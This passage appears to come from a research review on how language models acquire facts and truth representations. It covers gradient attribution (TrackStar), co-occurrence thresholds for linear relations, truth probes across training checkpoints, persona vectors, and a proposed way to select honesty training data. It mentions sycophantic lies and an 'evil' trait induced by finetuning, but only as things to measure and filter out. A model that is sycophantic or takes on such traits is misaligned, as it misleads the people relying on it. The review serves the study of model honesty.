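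The paper's method, TrackStar, compares the gradient of each passage with the gradient of the answer, after scaling both gradients to the same magnitude so that long passages don't dominate. The paper compares TrackStar with BM25, an older word-matching search method, and with a text-embedding model. To measure real influence, it trains the finished model for one step on each retrieved passage and records how much the probability of the right answer rises.

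| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Text embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Word matching was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model more. In a second test, on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences annotated as linked to the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90. The one-step measure favours TrackStar because it is close to what TrackStar estimates.

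Many of the influential passages supported a guess at the answer. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. For a question about a writer's native language, the top passage said that the writer was born in Amsterdam. Some results were noise, such as a podcast listing returned for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

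This matters for honesty because a model can answer correctly with little basis. A study that counts a fact as known whenever the model completes it correctly will include some lucky guesses, and it is doubtful that the model represents those answers as true.

The researchers also traced 1,592 wrong answers. Only 7.1% of the top passages supported the answer the model gave, and many of the supported answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the answer key had "comedian". So most of the real errors look like guesses from partial information, which filtering out false documents would not have prevented. Popular misconceptions may be different, because people state them outright on the web.

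The gap between passages that state a fact and passages that teach it to the model is probably smaller in current models. The model studied here answered only 32.4% of a larger set of such prompts correctly, and TrackStar retrieved supporting passages more often as models grew and trained for longer. Part of the gap may also be an artefact of measuring at the end of training. Chang and colleagues point out that a model learns common facts early, after which their gradients are small. The passages that originally taught a fact may then appear to have no influence.

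### How often a fact has to appear

Counting documents requires no gradients. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked how often facts must appear in the training text before a model represents them linearly. They studied 25 relations, such as that between countries and their capitals.

For each relation, they tested whether a single linear formula could replace much of the model's computation:

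$$o \approx W s + b,$$

where $s$ is the activation for the subject ("France") in a middle layer, $o$ is the final activation that produces the answer ("Paris"), and $W$ and $b$ are the same for every country. They calculated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples. Their main measure, causality, is how often the formula can be used to change an answer, for example by editing the activation for Miles Davis so that the model says he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They counted a score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

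To get the frequencies, they searched about 2 trillion training tokens for some 10,000 names. They counted one co-occurrence each time a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. A relation's average count correlated strongly with its causality score (0.82). Relations passed a causality score of 0.9 once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The OLMo models' saved copies showed that it didn't matter whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

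A model can recall some relations without a linear formula, so a low causality score doesn't mean that it lacks the knowledge. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included examples, although the causality score was 0.44 and stars and their constellations had co-occurred only about 21 times on average.

In these formulas, $W$ maps France to Paris but does not separate true statements from false ones, so the formulas are not truth directions. The two are plausibly linked, because a model that reliably retrieves "Paris" can more easily detect the error in a sentence that has "Rome" instead, but Merullo and colleagues did not test this. Their counts also ignore what the text claims, so "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" both add to the count for Sydney and Australia. Enough repetition might therefore give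 a popular misconception a representation as tidy as a fact's, which would fit Krestnikov's finding that models favor the more frequent of two consistent answers.

The thresholds are also correlations in existing text, not the result of changing it. Facts that appear often also appear in more varied wording and concern more distinctive names. The saved checkpoints help a little, since the same relation crosses the threshold as training continues, but everything else about the model improves at the same time. An intervention could add a thousand 500-token documents for each of 100 rare facts, for a total of 50 million tokens, which is a tiny part of a modern pretraining run. Implanting a fact with synthetic documents took a roughly similar number of documents, which is encouraging, but those experiments started from a finished assistant, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

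Merullo and colleagues could also use the linearity measures to predict how often an object's name had appeared in the training text, to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Researchers who compare truth probes on models with secret training data could use such estimates to check that their test facts appeared about equally often in each model's data.

### When truth directions appear

A network with random weights has no truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* fitted four kinds of probe to an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B, and they scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals. All four scored 1.0 on the pretrained model.

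Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, tracked how truth representations developed across 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Probe accuracy on TruthfulQA improved during the first part of pretraining and then fluctuated, with the best results in the middle layers. Steering the finished chat model with a direction from the checkpoint halfway through training raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 73%, slightly more than a direction from the chat model itself (70%). The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell from 36.6% to 33.6%. The direction and the truthfulness test both came from TruthfulQA, so the gain in truthful answers may partly reflect a habit of contradicting the question.

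In the Pythia-6.9B checkpoints that Ravfogel and colleagues examined, the truth signal rose along with factual recall for most of training. But these measurements are noisy. Before the model had any training, the probe's AUROC was 0.38, when it should have been about 0.5. Late in training, it fell from 0.835 to 0.783 and returned to 0.831 within 23,000 steps, while factual recall kept improving. An AUROC difference of 0.05 between two data mixtures would therefore mean little without repeated runs.

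When a direction appears in training also depends on the test used to find it. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trained probes for moral content on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. After about 1,000 training steps, probes could distinguish sentences that differed in one morally loaded word, and their accuracy eventually reached 97%. When the moral difference depended on how several mild words combined, probes could detect it only after about 5,000 steps, and accuracy levelled off near 77%. Truth also usually depends on how words combine. "Paris is in Italy" is false, but neither "Paris" nor "Italy" is false alone. A truth probe that succeeds very early may therefore be detecting individual words that correlate with truth rather than truth itself.

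Language models can form representations of character traits early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, from 17 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B. They had the model continue text about a character with the trait and text about one without it, then subtracted the average activations. Vectors from the first 0.22% of pretraining could already steer the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining.

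A truth direction seems to take longer to form than a persona. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens. Pythia had been trained on roughly that much after 5,700 steps, when its truth probe was still near 0.65. The two studies used different models and measures, but the order makes sense because a model can learn to imitate a villain before it learns many facts. If the order is right, a developer would have more time to affect a truth direction than a persona, and could test an intervention by branching from a checkpoint saved partway through training.

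### Tracing a direction instead of an answer

Most attribution studies trace an output, such as the probability of "Addis Ababa". That leaves the representation out, because a document can make a true answer more likely without affecting how the model separates truth from falsehood. But $f$ in the influence formula can also be a measure of what happens inside the model. For a fixed truth direction $v$, one choice is the gap between true and false statements along it:

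$$f(\theta) = v^{\top}\big(\mu^{+}(\theta) - \mu^{-}(\theta)\big).$$

High-scoring documents would be those that widen the gap. This would also test the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which predicts that the highest-scoring documents contain several claims that are all true or all false.

No known study has traced truth representations back to the training samples that produce them, but Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads, the attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They scored training samples by their influence on these heads in small Pythia models, then retrained the models with the data changed. Removing the most influential samples, up to a tenth of the total, made the heads form later, and repeating those samples made them form sooner. Changing the same number of random samples had no such effect. Many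 of the most influential samples were repetitive material such as LaTeX and XML, which few people would have picked as important.

All the models eventually reached similar scores, so the selected data changed when the heads formed but had little effect on the end result. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads depend on the training text as a whole. In the four-token experiments, the share of falsehoods also mainly affected timing, except when it was zero. If truth directions in large models behave the same way, selecting data would help most with truths that a model is only beginning to separate from falsehoods when training ends.

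Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, traced finetuning data to persona vectors, using the projection of an activation onto the vector as $f$. They also showed how two much cheaper scores follow from the formula if we ignore $H$ and treat the link between weights and activations as the same for every text:

$$\text{vector filter} = v^{\top} a(\text{text}), \qquad \text{projection difference} = v^{\top}\big(a(\text{text}) - a(\text{model's own answer})\big).$$

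Here $a$ is the activation. The second score, from 2025 work on persona vectors, adjusts for what the model would have written anyway. Suppose one text scores 3.0 and the model's own answer scores 2.9, while another text scores 1.0 and the model's own answer scores −1.0. The vector filter ranks the first text higher, but the second would change the model more because its score is 2.0 above that of the model's own answer, compared with 0.1 for the first.

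To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues finetuned models on half ordinary and half harmful examples, removed the examples with the highest scores, and trained again. All the methods could reduce the "evil" trait, and full influence scores worked best. Computing those scores for 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 142 for the projection difference and 57 for the vector filter. On real assistant conversations, a model trained on the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

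The scores that take little compute became unreliable when the training data didn't resemble the trait. With flawed solutions to mathematics problems, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. That dataset is the closest of the four to plain falsehood, so this method may be a poor way to remove falsehoods from a corpus.

### Choosing text for an honesty mixture

Text that scores high on a persona vector for evil expresses evil, and training on it tends to make a model more evil. A high score on a truth direction instead means that the model already represents the text as true. A low score could mean that the text is false, or that it is true but the model hasn't learned it yet. A developer who kept only high-scoring text would therefore reinforce the model's mistakes and discard much of what it still has to learn. A direction for deception is closer to a persona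 vector, though it might respond mainly to text about villains and fraud.

A more careful procedure could go like this:

1. Fit a truth probe on varied statements, including negated ones and cases where the right answer breaks an instruction. Keep several kinds of falsehood, such as sycophantic lies, out of the probe's training data for the final test.
2. Score candidate documents sentence by sentence with the vector filter. For a shortlist, cut each document in the middle, let the model write its own continuation, and calculate the projection difference.
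3. Fact-check a random sample of sentences at every score level, to find out how often a low score means a falsehood.
4. Use the checked scores to arrange the text. Documents with consistently false claims on different topics could go together, or a source's average could inform its label.
5. Train small models on this mixture, on a random one, and on one that a simple text classifier selected, then compare them on the falsehoods set aside in the first step.

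The third step matters because false sentences are probably a minority. Suppose 1% of sentences are false, and the probe flags 90% of these and 5% of the true ones. Only about 15% of the flagged sentences would be false (0.9/5.85). The other 85% would be true, and would probably include a disproportionate share of surprising findings, corrections of popular myths and rare facts, which a probe is most likely to flag by mistake.

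Selecting data with a probe also magnifies whatever else the probe detects. Marks and Tegmark's probe for likely text would seem to be an excellent truth probe if tested only on Spanish translations, where a statement's probability correlates with its truth at 0.95. A developer who used it to select data would mostly collect familiar-sounding sentences, whether or not they were true.

In the fifth step, the comparison should include the compute used to find the data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that attribution is worth using only if the selection rules it produces outperform less compute-intensive ones on new text when both get the same total compute. They also warn against simply repeating the documents that most influenced a model in the past, because a document's value depends on what the model already knows, and one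 that helped early on may no longer help.

In their main example, selecting individual tokens worked better than selecting whole documents. In 2025, Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the sources of toxicity in a small Pythia model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but noticeably damaged the model. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalised about 2% of individual tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Matlin and colleagues note that the tests all used the same body of text, so the rule might not work on other text.

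False claims are as localised as toxic language, since a reliable article can contain one wrong date and a hoax can be mostly accurate. But a token-level penalty suits toxicity better than falsehood, because the words in a false sentence are usually harmless, and a model may need to see the sentence to learn how false claims differ from true ones. If a probe selects the training data, the model may also learn the probe's errors, and the same probe could not detect them.
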